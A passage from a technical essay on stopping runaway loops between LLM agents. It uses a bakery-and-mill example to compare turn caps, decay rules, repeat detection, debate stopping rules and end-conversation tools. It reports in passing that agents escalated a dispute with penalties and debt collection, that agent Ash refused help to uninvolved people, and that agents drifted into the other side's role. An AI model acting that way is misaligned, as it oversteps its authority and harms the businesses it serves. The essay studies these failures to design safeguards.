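A limit can work as written and still never stop a loop. The mill's sales agent and delivery agent, which pass the bakery's discount request back and forth, could each have a limit of 10 model calls. If the program resets an agent's counter whenever that agent receives a handoff, the loop can continue without either agent reaching its limit.

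The sales agent makes one model call to read the request and another to pass it on, which brings its counter to 2. The delivery agent does the same. When the request comes back, the sales agent's counter resets to 0. After 100 handoffs the agents have made 200 model calls, but neither counter has gone above 2.

The repair is to give the request itself a counter:

calls on this request = sales agent's calls + delivery agent's calls

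With a limit of 20 calls, the program stops the exchange after ten handoffs. The counter must stay with the request, outside both agents, and include calls by any helper agents they start. Otherwise an agent could continue the loop through a helper whose count starts at zero.

OpenAI's toolkit already counts this way within a single run. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, a handoff changes the current agent but continues the same loop, so the count doesn't reset. But OpenAI describes a run as "a single logical turn in a chat conversation". If the bakery's program starts a new run for each incoming message, its agent gets ten new model calls to answer each compliment and needs only one, so the default limit would never stop the flour agents.

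The bakery and the mill also have no common program that could hold a counter. Each can still count the messages about a given order and stop replying at 20, and the exchange ends if either one does.

### Loops outside every limit

Hou and colleagues use the term "bound coverage" for whether a limit applies to the path that repeats. Their program looks for infinite agentic loops in source code by mapping how model calls, tools and handoffs can lead to one another, then checking whether a limit covers each circular path. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit, and neither does a cap on an inner agent if an outer loop can keep calling that agent.

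This search produced 340 candidates in the 6,549 projects. GPT-5.5 reduced them to 74 reports, and the researchers confirmed 68 by reading the code. The other six had limits that the program had failed to recognise. Of the confirmed loops, 17 were unlimited retries, 16 were repeated tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no turn limit.

One confirmed loop is in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty answer, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again, so each failure makes the next call longer. The code sets no limit on retries. If a loop like this ran inside a single LangGraph step, LangGraph would count one super-step no matter how many times the loop called the model.

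The 68 loops were in 47 projects, or 0.7 percent of the total, but this figure can't be applied to agent projects in general because the program covers only Python code written with eight toolkits and leaves out exchanges like the flour agents' thanks. Hou and colleagues also reviewed 239 places that other AI tools had flagged and found seven missed loops, but all of these places were in the 264 projects where their program had already found candidates. Nobody checked the other 6,285 projects, so the number of missed loops across the whole collection is unknown.

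The count also doesn't measure how often these loops run away. A retry loop with no limit does no harm if the model's second answer is usable.

### Marks and hop counts

Email had runaway loops long before language models. If two people go on holiday and both set up automatic replies, the first reply triggers the second, which triggers another, and the two mailboxes could keep exchanging notices for two weeks.

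To prevent reply loops, email standards have programs mark automatic replies with a header, a line of information that most readers never see. A program that receives a marked message doesn't answer it automatically. Many holiday responders also write to each person only once every few days, which protects against programs that omit the mark.

Mail servers have a separate defence against messages that travel in circles. Each server adds a line to the message's header and rejects the message if it has more of these lines than a set limit, usually at least 100. This hop count wouldn't stop the two holiday responders, because each reply is a new message whose count starts from zero.

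The first rule doesn't transfer neatly to agents. All the messages between the bakery's agent and the mill's agent are automatic, so if neither answered marked messages, the bakery would never get any flour. A better rule is to count automatic messages since a person last took part:

count(reply) = count(message received) + 1

The program sends the count with the message and stops replying when the count reaches, say, 20. Only a message from the baker or the miller resets the count to zero. The program should do the counting, because a model might copy the number wrongly or leave it out.

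A limit on agent replies requires a reliable way to distinguish agents from people. OpenClaw (2026) labels messages that come from another agent session, so that anyone reading the history can tell them from a user's messages. The label alone doesn't stop a reply, but a rule that counts agent messages can use it to identify them.

Chat platforms differ in how much of the work of preventing loops they leave to developers. Discord labels bot accounts but lets bots read each other's messages, so each bot's developer has to decide whether to ignore other bots. Slack's toolkit for building bots ignores a bot's own messages by default, which stops a bot from answering itself but doesn't stop two bots from answering each other. For years, Telegram didn't show bots each other's messages in groups. That rule stops loops even when developers are careless, but it also prevents useful exchanges such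 as the flour order.

In a group, limiting who may reply is a less drastic option. In the earlier example, seven agents each answer one message in five. If each message names three agents that may answer, the reply rate R falls from 1.2 to 0.6 and the average exchange has 2.5 messages. The improvement will be smaller if agents answer more readily when they are named.

A hop limit doesn't restrict how many replies each message gets. Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection* describes a similar limit for ordinary web software, which counts how many times in a row one automatic process starts another. A process that starts 1,000 others directly has gone only one level deep. For agents with a hop limit of H, the average total is

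1 + R + R² + … + R^H

With a limit of 10 hops, a single message leads to a total of about 32 messages if R, the average number of replies to each message, is 1.2, and about 88,600 if R is 3. A group therefore needs a limit on total messages as well.

### What a cap costs

Any cap low enough to matter will sometimes stop useful work. LangChain's page on the recursion error says that complex graphs may reach the default limit naturally, and suggests raising it. The krishnaik.in tutorial says that raising the limit is almost never the fix. Which advice is right depends on whether the last few steps achieved anything, which the step count doesn't show.

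A cap also doesn't prevent or undo harm done before the limit is reached. The bookkeeping agent approves 200 sacks on its first turn, well within any turn or token limit. In the dispute over late flour, a limit of four turns would take effect just after the mill's agent had called in the debt collectors. Stopping the messages then wouldn't withdraw the penalty fee or pay the money that the bakery withheld.

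In the attacks that Hou and colleagues consider, someone who can't change an agent's code sends it requests or documents that make it repeat costly steps. A cap limits the cost of each request, but it can also let the attacker shut other people out. Suppose the mill allows its agent 1,000 turns a day. Someone who starts 50 pointless exchanges of 20 turns each uses them all, and the bakery can't order. If each customer is limited to 100 turns, one account can use only a tenth of the total, but an attacker who can open ten accounts can still use all 1,000.

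### Choosing the number

The lengths of past successful exchanges are a good basis for a cap. Suppose the bakery has records of 200 completed orders. Half took no more than 6 turns, 198 took no more than 18, and the longest took 26. A cap of 18 turns would have cut off two of these orders, and a cap of 26 would have cut off none.

The higher cap adds little to the cost of each runaway exchange. With 300-token messages at the prices used earlier, an exchange that reaches the cap costs about 22 cents at 18 turns and 41 cents at 26. If one exchange in 100 runs away, the higher cap costs about $1.90 more per 1,000 exchanges and saves about ten orders. The higher cap is worth having if an order is worth more than 19 cents.

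A generous cap therefore makes sense when wasted tokens are the only danger. When agents can withhold payments or cancel orders, limiting those actions separately, perhaps to one per dispute, makes more sense than shortening every conversation.

If the bakery already had a cap of 20 turns, its records can't include an order that needed 26, so the developer should raise the cap for a trial period first. Also, 200 orders are too few to judge rare cases by. Even though none took more than 26 turns, up to 1.5 percent of future orders could plausibly do so.

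Different tasks also need different caps. Bernstein's *Explicit max_turns on task create* describes a system that computes each agent's turn cap from the complexity of the task, the speed of the model and the time available. A fast model gets more turns than a slow one when both have the same time available.

The reply to nirgi suggests using two limits. The first is a limit on model and tool calls, which the developer sets according to what the task needs, and the agent can end cleanly when it reaches this limit. The second is LangGraph's own limit, set five to ten times higher than the longest run should need, to catch programming errors.

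### What to leave behind

When a LangGraph run exceeds its recursion limit, the program raises an error and doesn't return the unfinished work. One way to keep that work is to save the agent's state after every step. The program can then resume from the last saved step with a higher limit, but if it does this automatically, the limit no longer stops a runaway loop.

OpenAI's toolkit can return a prepared message instead of an error. OpenAI's example is "I couldn't finish within the turn limit", followed by a request to narrow the task. That message would not tell the baker whether the flour is on its way. A useful record would list what the two businesses agreed, which orders and payments went through, and what still needs an answer. The program should take the completed actions from its tool records rather than from an agent's summary, since the AI Village showed how easily agents accept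 a mistaken summary as fact.

thomas-lab-openai proposed adding one final turn after the limit, with tools switched off. The agent could use it to explain what remained to be done, but couldn't place another order.

Stopping a run can't undo actions outside the program, such as an order the mill has already received, although the krishnaik.in tutorial says that "nothing is left half applied". Resuming the run can also repeat those actions. LangChain warns that when LangGraph retries an interrupted step, it runs the step again from the beginning, including any outside actions, so the bakery's agent could order the flour twice. If each order keeps the same number when it is resent, the mill can recognise the duplicate and ignore it.

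An agent could prepare for the limit if it knew how close it was. It probably can't work this out alone, since leading models have failed to predict when they would use up a token budget. In LangGraph, a developer could read the number of remaining steps from a value called RemainingSteps and pass it to the model. Knowing the number could help the bakery's agent settle the delivery date before it runs out of turns, but it could also make a dispute worse, as a known deadline did in Chupilkin's games. A developer could test the effect by running the same 200 tasks twice under the same cap, showing the agents the number only the second time, and comparing how many tasks they finish and how many disputes they escalate.

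## Decay rules and progress checks

A cap of 18 turns has no effect until it ends the exchange after turn 18. A decay rule makes each further reply less likely, later or shorter than the last. A progress check tests whether recent turns have changed anything that matters to the task, regardless of how long the exchange has run.

### Decay with depth

Suppose a program counts how many replies lead from the opening message to the current one. Under a decay rule, a message k steps from the start brings on average

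R × d^k

new messages, where R is the reply rate without the rule and d is a fixed number below 1. To apply the rule, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 whenever an agent is due to reply, and lets the reply go ahead only if the number is below d^k.

The seven agents from the earlier example each answer one message in five, so R is 1.2 and their exchanges can grow without limit. With d = 0.8, the opening message still brings 1.2 replies, but each of those brings only 0.96, and each of the next brings 0.77. The average number of messages at each level is then

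1, 1.2, 1.15, 0.88, 0.54, 0.27, 0.11, …

which adds up to about 5.2. A limit of 10 hops would allow the same group about 32.

The average total is finite for any R, because repeated multiplication by d eventually brings R × d^k below one half. From then on, each level is less than half the size of the one before, so the levels after any given one add up to less than that level. With R = 3, the levels grow for five rounds before they shrink, and the total is about 141 messages, compared with 88,600 under the 10-hop limit.

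This holds even if agents become more likely to reply as the history fills with pleasantries. In a group of seven where each agent answers a message at most once, no message can get more than six replies, so the average number of replies per message never exceeds 6 × d^k. The rule fails if agents can restart the count. On Moltbook, agents wrote most of their comments directly under a post, where the depth is always 1, so a rule based on depth would have little effect on them. Counting automatic messages since a person last took part would work better.

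The rule often cuts off exchanges that need every message. A six-message flour order has five replies, and with d = 0.8 the chance that all five go through is 11 percent. The bakery could start the decay after 18 messages, which was enough for 198 of its 200 past orders. The flour agents' compliments would then stop after about 20 messages on average. But the one order that took 26 messages would almost never finish, so a decay rule has little advantage over a cap when only two agents are talking. It is more useful in groups, where each message can still bring many replies under a depth limit.

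Shortening replies is gentler than dropping them. If the first reply is limited to 300 tokens and the limit shrinks by a fifth each time, the eleventh is limited to about 32, which is enough to confirm a delivery date. All the replies together can't exceed 1,500 tokens. Short messages don't end an exchange, though. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 shortened their messages to single emoji without any rule and kept trading them.

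The same factor can limit actions. If both programs in the dispute over late flour scale down their agents' permitted moves with d = 0.8, the amounts go $100, $150, $180, $173, $133, $82, instead of growing by half each time. The dispute still gets worse at first, and both businesses have to apply the rule.

Moltbook's threads faded even faster without any such rule. In the threads that *Fast Response or Silence* examined, a post received 5.57 direct replies on average, a comment on the post received 0.153, and a reply to that comment received 0.008. If the rate had stayed at 0.153, the third level would have held about 4,500 comments, but it held about 240. Agents' replies can therefore fall off steeply with depth, but the agents' schedules may explain the drop, so these figures don't show that imposing a decay would help. The case for imposing one rests on the model above and on experience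 in computer networks.

### Delays and allowances

Computers on early Ethernet networks shared a single cable, and when two of them transmitted at once, neither message got through. Each then waited a random time before trying again. The range of possible waits doubled after each of the first ten collisions, and a computer gave up after 16 failed attempts.

This method suits floods like the one in Anthropic's bandwidth experiment, where the random part of the delay would keep similar agents from all retrying at once. It suits the flour agents less well because they continue when a thank-you arrives, whereas a network retries when a message fails. Their delay has to grow with each reply, whether or not anything went wrong.

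A cooldown is a fixed minimum wait before each reply. An allowance lets agents send a few messages quickly and then refills at a fixed rate. Suppose the flour agents would otherwise exchange a message every 30 seconds:

| Rule for the exchange | Messages in 9 hours | Messages in a week |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1,080 | 20,160 |
| Cooldown of 10 minutes | 54 | 1,008 |
| Allowance of 10, plus one an hour | 19 | 178 |
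| Delay that starts at 1 minute and doubles | 9 | 13 |

Every rule lowers the cost per hour, but none ends the loop. The doubling delay still allows a nineteenth reply within the year, and a program that caps the delay at an hour would let the agents exchange 24 messages a day forever. A delay can also make each message more expensive if it is longer than the caching discount lasts. The main benefit of a delay is that the baker finds 9 or 19 messages in the morning instead of 1,080.

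Attention on Moltbook also fades with time. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the rate of new comments on a post falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the time since the post appeared, much as on Twitter. If the rate fell exactly as 1/t, an exchange would slow down steadily but the total number of comments would grow without limit, because hours 10 to 100 would bring as many comments as hours 1 to 10. The fitted curve fell somewhat faster, as 1/t^1.23, which gives a finite total.

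A doubling delay also slows real work far too much. An 18-message order would take 91 days. The program could avoid this by resetting the delay whenever a turn makes progress, but it would then need a way to recognise progress.

### Matching repeated actions

The simplest progress check looks for an agent that does the same thing again and gets the same result. Let a(t) be the agent's action at step t and o(t) the result it observed. The check counts matches among the last w steps:

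count(t) = number of steps i from t − w + 1 to t where a(i) = a(t) and o(i) = o(t)

and acts when the count reaches a threshold n. Including the result matters, because running a test again after changing the code is sensible. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, use a strict version that treats even one repeat, at any distance, as a loop.

Working tools allow more repetition. OpenHands' *agent stuck detector*, part of a toolkit for coding agents, flags an agent after four identical pairs of action and result, three repeats of an action that ends in an error, or six rounds of alternating between two pairs. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes a check that covers the last 30 tool calls, warns at 10 repeats and blocks at 20. The check ignores details that change every time, such as message numbers and timestamps, because they would make every result look new. OpenClaw leaves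 the check off by default and recommends it for smaller models, saying that leading models rarely need it.

OpenClaw does run one check by default. When a conversation outgrows the context window, OpenClaw shortens the history and tries again, and it aborts the run if the agent then makes the same call with the same result three times. Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest why shortening the history is risky. They took 300 histories from the small model Qwen3-8B and had it choose its next action with and without the record of its latest call. It repeated the call 3.3 percent of the time with the record and 48.8 percent without it. A check that relies on the agent's shortened history may lose the same record, so the program should keep a separate log.

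Blocking repeated calls doesn't help a stuck agent make progress. In Chen and colleagues' main test, Qwen3-8B worked through puzzles that need many tool calls, with its history summarised whenever it passed about 4,000 tokens. The model looped in 57.3 percent of tasks. Refusing exact duplicates lowered this to 46.7 percent but left the success rate almost unchanged, at about 25 percent. The model kept proposing calls it had already made about as often as before.

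Training worked much better. Chen and colleagues found places where the model had looped and later escaped, and trained it to prefer the action that broke the loop over the repeated one. The share of tasks with loops fell to 6.1 percent, and the average number of steps fell from 15 to under 5. Success stayed at about 26 percent, so most of the original steps had evidently contributed nothing. The tests used single agents solving puzzles, and the result may not carry over to conversations in which two agents keep exchanging compliments.

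### What exact matching gets wrong

The flour agents could unintentionally evade an exact-match check. One writes "It was a pleasure doing business", then "What a delight to work with such a reliable partner", then "We couldn't ask for a better mill". The three messages serve the same purpose, but no two are identical, so the count never rises above 1.

OpenHands' detector might miss even identical messages in a conversation between agents. It checks only what has happened since the last user message, so if a program passes the other agent's messages as user messages, the count of repeats would restart at every turn.

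Exact matching also stops some agents that are doing their job. Suppose the baker's agent asks the mill's tracking system every five minutes whether the truck has left, and gets "not yet" until the truck leaves an hour later. A limit of four identical results would stop the agent after 15 minutes. The repeated answers are useful because the truck could have left since the previous check.

A higher threshold would let this agent finish but would also let real loops run longer. OpenRouter's *doom loop detection* describes two remedies that are more precise. Developers can exempt a tool that repeats harmlessly, or they can define which details make two calls count as the same. If the comparison included the time, every check on the truck would count as new, which would have the same effect as an exemption. A better solution would be for the mill to send one message when the truck leaves, so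 that the agent has no reason to keep asking.

### Comparing meaning

A similarity check can catch the reworded thanks. The program turns each message into a list of numbers, as in the studies of attractors, and measures the distance between messages. Maiti and colleagues used this check on their conversations between Mistral Nemo and Llama 2, marking a conversation as repetitive when the distance between consecutive messages stayed below a cutoff for three steps in a row. The distance gave a clearer signal than counts of shared words or phrases, which can miss paraphrases. Maiti and colleagues chose the cutoffs by comparing the results with conversations they had labelled by hand, so a bakery would need to label some of its own conversations.

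The program should compare each message with the same agent's earlier messages as well as with the message just before it. If the bakery's agent always praises the flour and the mill's agent always praises the bread, consecutive messages may look quite different even though each agent is repeating itself exactly.

Haggling causes the opposite error. "We could do $31.50 a sack" and "We could do $31 a sack" are nearly identical in wording and probably in meaning, but the price has moved. Two agents closing a $10 gap in 50-cent steps could exchange 20 such messages while making progress with each one.

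*Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (2025) combines the two approaches. Its program first looks for a recurring pattern in the sequence of calls, then measures similarity to confirm that the content also repeats. This saves computation and should prevent some false alarms. But in a plain conversation, every turn consists of reading a message and sending one, so the pattern always recurs and only the similarity check can identify a loop.

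### Checking the task itself

The program can check what the messages have changed instead of judging the messages themselves. Before and after each turn, it compares the shared files or the record of the order (quantity, price, delivery date, address and payment). If nothing has changed for six turns, it stops the exchange. This check would catch the flour agents' thanks however they were worded.

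A state can change without any progress being made, though. The file that Ash had to both watch and update changed at every check, and so does a calendar in which two agents keep overwriting each other's entries. A program can catch the calendar conflict by storing a hash of each past state and checking whether one recurs. It can avoid Ash's problem by ignoring timestamps when it compares states. But in the dispute over late flour, every penalty and cancellation changes the record to a new state, so a simple comparison would count each one as progress.

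Checking progress against a list of open items is a stricter test. The flour order starts with five open items, and the program requires the agents to settle at least one every six turns. If settled items stay settled, the exchange must end within 30 turns, however the agents word their messages. A penalty fee settles none of the items, so the rule would end the dispute too. Unlike a plain cap on turns, this rule stops an exchange after six turns without progress but allows a productive one up to 30.

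Someone has to write the list of items to settle, which is easy for an order and hard for open-ended research. A difficult item may also take seven turns of useful work to settle. And the check doesn't measure whether the agents settled an item well, so the bookkeeping agent's approval of 200 sacks would count as progress.

### Stopping a debate when answers settle

In a debate over a question with a definite answer, a program can measure progress by whether the answers are still changing. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, had seven copies of a model debate each question for up to ten rounds. After every round, they counted how many of the seven were right on each question and fitted a distribution to the counts. They then calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

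D(t) = the largest gap between F(t) and F(t−1)

where F(t) is the cumulative distribution after round t. They stopped the debate once D had stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

Across 22 combinations of models and tests, the debates stopped after 2 to 8 rounds, or about 5 on average. Accuracy was a third of a percentage point lower on average than after ten rounds, and at most 1.03 points lower. It was slightly lower in 18 combinations, unchanged in four and higher in none.

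A ten-round debate is not always a good standard to match, because debate can lower accuracy. On one set of reasoning questions, seven copies of Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.8 percent by voting and 74.0 percent after debating. The stopping test saved three of the ten rounds there, but voting without debate would have saved all ten.

The test also requires knowing which agents are right, so a program can't use it on a question nobody has answered yet. It gives one stopping point for a whole set of questions. In practice, it is a way to choose a turn budget from past cases, as the bakery did with its 200 orders.

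Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tests a rule that decides separately for each question. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro debated, and after each round another call to Opus 4.6 scored their agreement from 0 to 1. From 40 practice questions on each test, Morandi estimated how likely each score s was in debates that ended with a right answer, f₁(s), and in those that ended with a wrong one, f₀(s). The program then kept a running total:

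total = sum over rounds of log( f₁(s) / f₀(s) )

The debate stopped after eight rounds, or earlier if the total rose above 2.94 or fell below −2.94. These limits correspond to a 5 percent target for each kind of error. With the settings from Morandi's simulation, a score of 0.85 adds 4.7 to the total and ends the debate at once. A score of 0.6 adds 0.9, so it would take four rounds with that score to end the debate.

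The results depended on the subject. On school mathematics problems, debates lasted 1.01 rounds on average and took about 4 model calls, compared with 15 for a debate fixed at five rounds. Accuracy was 97 percent, compared with 99 for the fixed debate, a difference that could be due to chance. On multiple-choice questions from many fields, the agents agreed strongly whether they were right or wrong, so the scores carried almost no information. The program ran to its eight-round limit on 99.5 percent of questions and used 2.1 times as many calls as the fixed debate, with about the same accuracy.

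A single vote without debate took 3 calls and scored 99.0 and 94.4 percent on the two tests, at least as high as either form of debate. The saving on mathematics therefore came from skipping rounds of debate that had no measurable benefit. Morandi also reports that a simpler rule, which stops when the agreement score barely changes, did no better than chance in simulation. The simulation wasn't a fair test of that rule, because it drew each round's score independently, so a small change between rounds carried no information.

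*SMADE-IE* (2026), a method in which agents debate how to label information in a text, combines decay with a progress check. The program gives less and less weight to evidence that is repeatedly weakened in the debate, and it stops when one label is clearly ahead or when the probabilities hardly change between rounds. Its designers argue that further debate adds little at that point. But the decay also shrinks the changes between rounds, so the probabilities may settle partly because the program is giving the evidence less weight.

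### Stable answers can be wrong

A stability check can show that more talk is unlikely to change an answer, which is enough to justify ending the conversation, but it doesn't show that the answer is right. In the debates that Hu and colleagues studied, the seven copies had often reached full agreement by the second round, whether on a right answer or a wrong one, and both outcomes are equally stable.

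Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had three different models debate difficult multiple-choice questions for four rounds. Of the questions on which the models disagreed at first, 23.9 percent ended with all three agreeing on a wrong answer. A program that stops the debate once all the models agree would accept every one of these wrong answers.

Waiting longer to see whether an agreement lasts helps little. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), agents debated whether documents were relevant to a search. When researchers continued 651 debates that had reached agreement in the first round, 96 percent of the agreements survived the second. Further rounds did not consistently reduce the share of wrong agreements, and in cases still unclear after round two, they made agents more likely to wrongly call a document irrelevant.

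Wang and colleagues separate the decision to stop from the decision to act. Each agent gives a probability for every option. The program averages these probabilities and keeps the options whose average is above a threshold, which is set using questions with known answers. If exactly one option remains, the program acts on it. Otherwise it refers the question to a person. At the end of the debates, the method caught 81.9 percent of the 586 unanimous wrong answers and would have acted on the other 106 or so. Simpler probability thresholds caught a similar share. All these methods need past questions with reliable answers, which the bakery has for routine flour orders but probably not for its first purchase of 200 sacks.

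## Letting agents stop, stay silent or hold their role

An agent may recognise that an exchange is over well before a turn limit or a progress check ends it. This helps only if the agent can stop replying, because a message saying that the conversation is over gives the other agent another message to answer.

### The agent that was done responding

Ash's many announcements that it was done responding followed a dispute over its post naming six researchers without their consent. One of them complained, rejected Ash's offer to remove the name, and kept demanding more until Ash agreed to leave the chat server. Ash then refused to help people who had no part in the dispute, but kept sending messages. Shapira and colleagues explain that it couldn't filter incoming messages or halt its own processing. After more than an hour, its owner told it that the server was Ash's, and Ash agreed to stay.

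A tool for muting one person would have let Ash end the dispute and keep working for everyone else. Without such a tool, a model can only write that it is staying silent. In an informal test, a user kept sending Claude 3.5 Sonnet the word "hi". The model warned that it would stop responding, then replied "[No response]". A person would understand this, but another agent would have received one more message to answer.

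When a model calls an end-conversation tool, the program stops prompting the model in that conversation. If a bakery's agent uses the tool to end a conversation with a mill's agent about a flour order, the bakery's program can send the mill a closing notice. The mill's program should then close its own copy of the conversation without giving its agent a turn, because the agent may otherwise reply to thank the bakery for the notice.

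### What agents do when they can leave

When Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 end their open-ended conversations with each other, the copies ended them after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual phase. They still thanked each other profusely, but they did it to close the conversation, as people do.

Anthropic reports only that average, so a few conversations may have been long. If each turn had a one in seven chance of ending the conversation, about 1 percent of conversations would pass 30 turns, so a cap would still be useful. Mentioning the option may also have encouraged the copies to use it.

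An agent that can end a conversation might also abandon useful work. Anthropic tested Opus 4 with 850 simulated users in 18 categories and counted how often it ended a conversation before turn 7. It did so most often when users asked for harmful content, privacy violations or sexual content, and least often when they asked for coding, legal advice or explanations. This is reassuring for short tasks, but the test doesn't show whether the model would abandon long ones.

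The agents in the hotel study by Shekkizhar and colleagues also had an end-conversation tool, and many still drifted from their roles. The hotel's agent was told to end the conversation once it had recorded a booking. In the John Smith case it sent a confirmation instead, and the customer agent then welcomed Mr. Smith to the hotel. Ending the conversation as instructed would have prevented that slip. But an end tool doesn't correct an agent that has switched roles mid-negotiation, because the agent still has a deal to close.

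### Silence as an answer

Ending the conversation is too drastic if the bakery's agent only needs to leave one thank-you unanswered. In OpenClaw, if the model's whole reply is the code word NO_REPLY, the program delivers nothing. It also hides the typing preview when a reply begins with that word, so that the recipient doesn't see part of it. OpenClaw intends this for background tasks and warns against using it for ordinary requests that need action.

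One agent with this option can end a loop of thanks. Suppose the mill's agent always answers, but the bakery's agent stays silent half the time. If E is the average number of messages that follow a thank-you from the mill, then

E = ½ × 0 + ½ × (2 + E), which gives E = 2

Silence also damps loops in groups. If the seven agents with a reply rate of 1.2 skipped a quarter of their replies, the rate would fall to 0.9 and an average exchange would have 10 messages. At 1.2, an exchange could grow without limit.

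OpenClaw uses a second code word, HEARTBEAT_OK, for its agents' regular check-ins. An agent with nothing to report replies with this word, and the program discards the reply. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat polling plan* (2025), the aim was to notify users only when something matters, and the model was instructed never to include the word in an alert.

At first, the program discarded any reply that contained HEARTBEAT_OK. If an agent had written "HEARTBEAT_OK for email, but the flour delivery has failed", its owner would not have seen the message. Clawdis' *fix*, written when the program had a different name, changed the program to discard a reply only if the word came at the start or end and no more than 30 other characters remained. That rule would deliver the flour alert but still discard "The oven is on fire. HEARTBEAT_OK".

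### When silence hides a fault

An owner who hears nothing from a scheduled check can't tell whether it found no problem or never ran. In the trial by Shapira and colleagues, scheduled checks often failed to run, and a person had to notice and restart them. Another agent in the trial, Quinn, repeatedly stopped mid-reply on politically sensitive subjects because the model's provider returned an "unknown error". A program that treated every missing reply as deliberate would hide both faults.

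A safer program would record the time and result of every check, including the silent ones. Checks every 30 minutes should produce 48 entries a day, and a separate timer could alert the baker if no entry appeared for 70 minutes. The log would show that the agent had replied, but not that it had checked properly. The baker could test this by occasionally planting a harmless problem, such as a fake late delivery, to see whether the agent reports it.

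Silence can also cause a deadlock if the mill's agent is waiting for an answer. The bakery could let its agent stay silent only when a message contains no request and the order has no open items. Otherwise, the agent would have to answer or refer the question to a person.

### Stronger instructions and reminders

A drifting agent may need help keeping its role more than it needs a way to stop. Shekkizhar and colleagues first tried stronger system prompts. The simplest told the agent it was a customer agent. The next told it to act as someone who needed a room and wanted good value. The strongest added that it represented only the customer's interests and wasn't responsible for the hotel's success. Gemini 2.5 Flash's echoing rate stayed high with all three, and results for OpenAI's models were mixed.

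This test of instructions could have been stronger. The published hotel prompt has no rule against the agent speaking as the hotel or confirming its own booking, and a prompt with such a rule might have worked better. The published prompt also tells the agent first that it is booking a room "for yourself" and then "on behalf of a human".

The researchers also tried reminding agents of their identity every few turns. Their program added the reminder to the agent's own last message in the history, under a heading about reasserting its identity. Agents then imitated the reminder as they did other text in the history, copying its heading into the messages they sent, which disordered the conversation. One customer agent wrote as if it were the hotel, then added "You are a customer agent" at the end.

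Reminders work better when they stay out of the transcript. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Leins, Haase and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with ADHD who told a friend about their school day. Across 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, four model judges repeatedly scored the student's symptoms from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The program showed each reminder only to the student agent, for its next reply, and then removed it.

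A two-sentence reminder slowed the later decline by 22 to 27 percent, and repeating the full description slowed it by 35 to 38 percent. Sending reminders only after detecting drift worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule. The benefit faded quickly. Scores stayed roughly level across intervals with a reminder and fell by about five points across intervals without one, although the latter included the steep early decline.

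The best method used another model to write a correction for the specific behaviour that had changed, which slowed the later decline by 87 percent. Over the whole conversation, including the part before any correction, the average score fell 61 percent less than without reminders. But the correcting model saw the judges' scores on the same 18 symptoms used to measure success, so it could target those symptoms directly. The method may also work less well against echoing, because a student losing a symptom is a different failure from a student starting to speak in the friend's role.

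Reminders can also do more than restore a role. Ding and colleagues found that adding a single exchange as an anchor restored a coding assistant's usual manner, but they describe the anchor as making the assistant more compliant in general, rather than curing drift. More compliance could both help and hurt the bakery's agent if the mill's agent is making the requests.

### Making the agent state its role

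Shekkizhar and colleagues had more success, cutting echoing to about 9 percent, when they required each reply to have a field for the agent's role followed by one for its message. The program passed only the message to the other agent. With this format, the agent states its role just before writing each message, so the reminder comes before a slip instead of after one.

The comparison with the study's overall rates of 33 to 38 percent is misleading because the researchers tested the role field only on GPT and Sonnet models. They left out Gemini models, which couldn't combine tools with this format, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest echoing rates. Without the field, GPT-5 echoed in 2 to 10 percent of conversations, depending on the type of sale, and GPT-4.1 in 5 to 13 percent, so both had little room to improve. GPT-4o had more room, since it echoed in 17 to 58 percent.

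Weighting these three models equally gives a baseline of about 16 percent, using the midpoint of each range for the first two and the average of the three sales for GPT-4o. A fall from 16 to 9 percent would be useful but much smaller than a fall from 38 to 9. This baseline is only a rough guide because it leaves out Sonnet and OpenAI's o3.

The program could also check the role field, though the researchers didn't test this. If the bakery's agent wrote "hotel agent" or "flour supplier" as its role, the program could reject the message and request another. The check would miss an agent that stated the right role and then wrote for the wrong side.

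Relabelling the history, which eliminated echoing in Luo and Laban's work, may be an even better first step because it needs no reminder or extra field. However, nobody seems to have tried it in the hotel negotiations.

### Models that interrupt their own loops

Some newer models change the subject without outside help. The forum post *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* describes a conversation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were free to discuss anything. For seven messages they commented on their own conversation. In the eighth, one called this "almost too comfortable" and proposed a story about two AIs on a forum outside time. The change of subject didn't get them out of the conversation. They wrote the story together, thanked each other, and finished by trading single dots.

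The eighth message was generated twice more, and both times the copies again turned to telling a story. This is weaker evidence than three separate conversations would be, because all three versions had the same first seven messages, which already included offers to tell a story or build a world. In one of the new versions, the model's written reasoning mentions bringing "something new" but doesn't identify a loop.

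To explain the change, readers of the post suggested that training on long tasks may teach a model to try another approach when it is stuck, and that awareness of its limited context window may give it a reason to move on. One reader found Sonnet 4.5 better than earlier versions at avoiding loops in coding, though it still got stuck when tools failed. Another said the change might have appeared in this test by chance.

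The outcome of a single conversation could well be due to chance. Copies of Sonnet 4.5 got stuck in the comparison by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, so the model doesn't reliably interrupt itself. Prompts also matter. Flux ended its confused exchange with Ash unaided, but the relay instructions kept the same two agents going for days.

Training probably helps models notice repetition, but noticing it isn't enough to stop a loop. *Section 7*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model tends to wind down chats with people earlier than they expect. Yet more than half of its conversations with itself ended in circular talk about not ending. A good test would give half of the model's self-conversations an end-conversation tool and use the same opening prompts for all of them. If the conversations with the tool ended after a few turns, the lack of a way to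 leave would explain most of the looping.

### Mixing different models

Pairing different models can weaken a shared habit, but it can also spread one, since partners in the debates run by Ko and Geiping picked up each other's styles. In the forum post's example, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 began by discussing consciousness and ended up praising each other as the universe "giggling at its own reflection". When Claude wrote a farewell, Kimi answered it at length.

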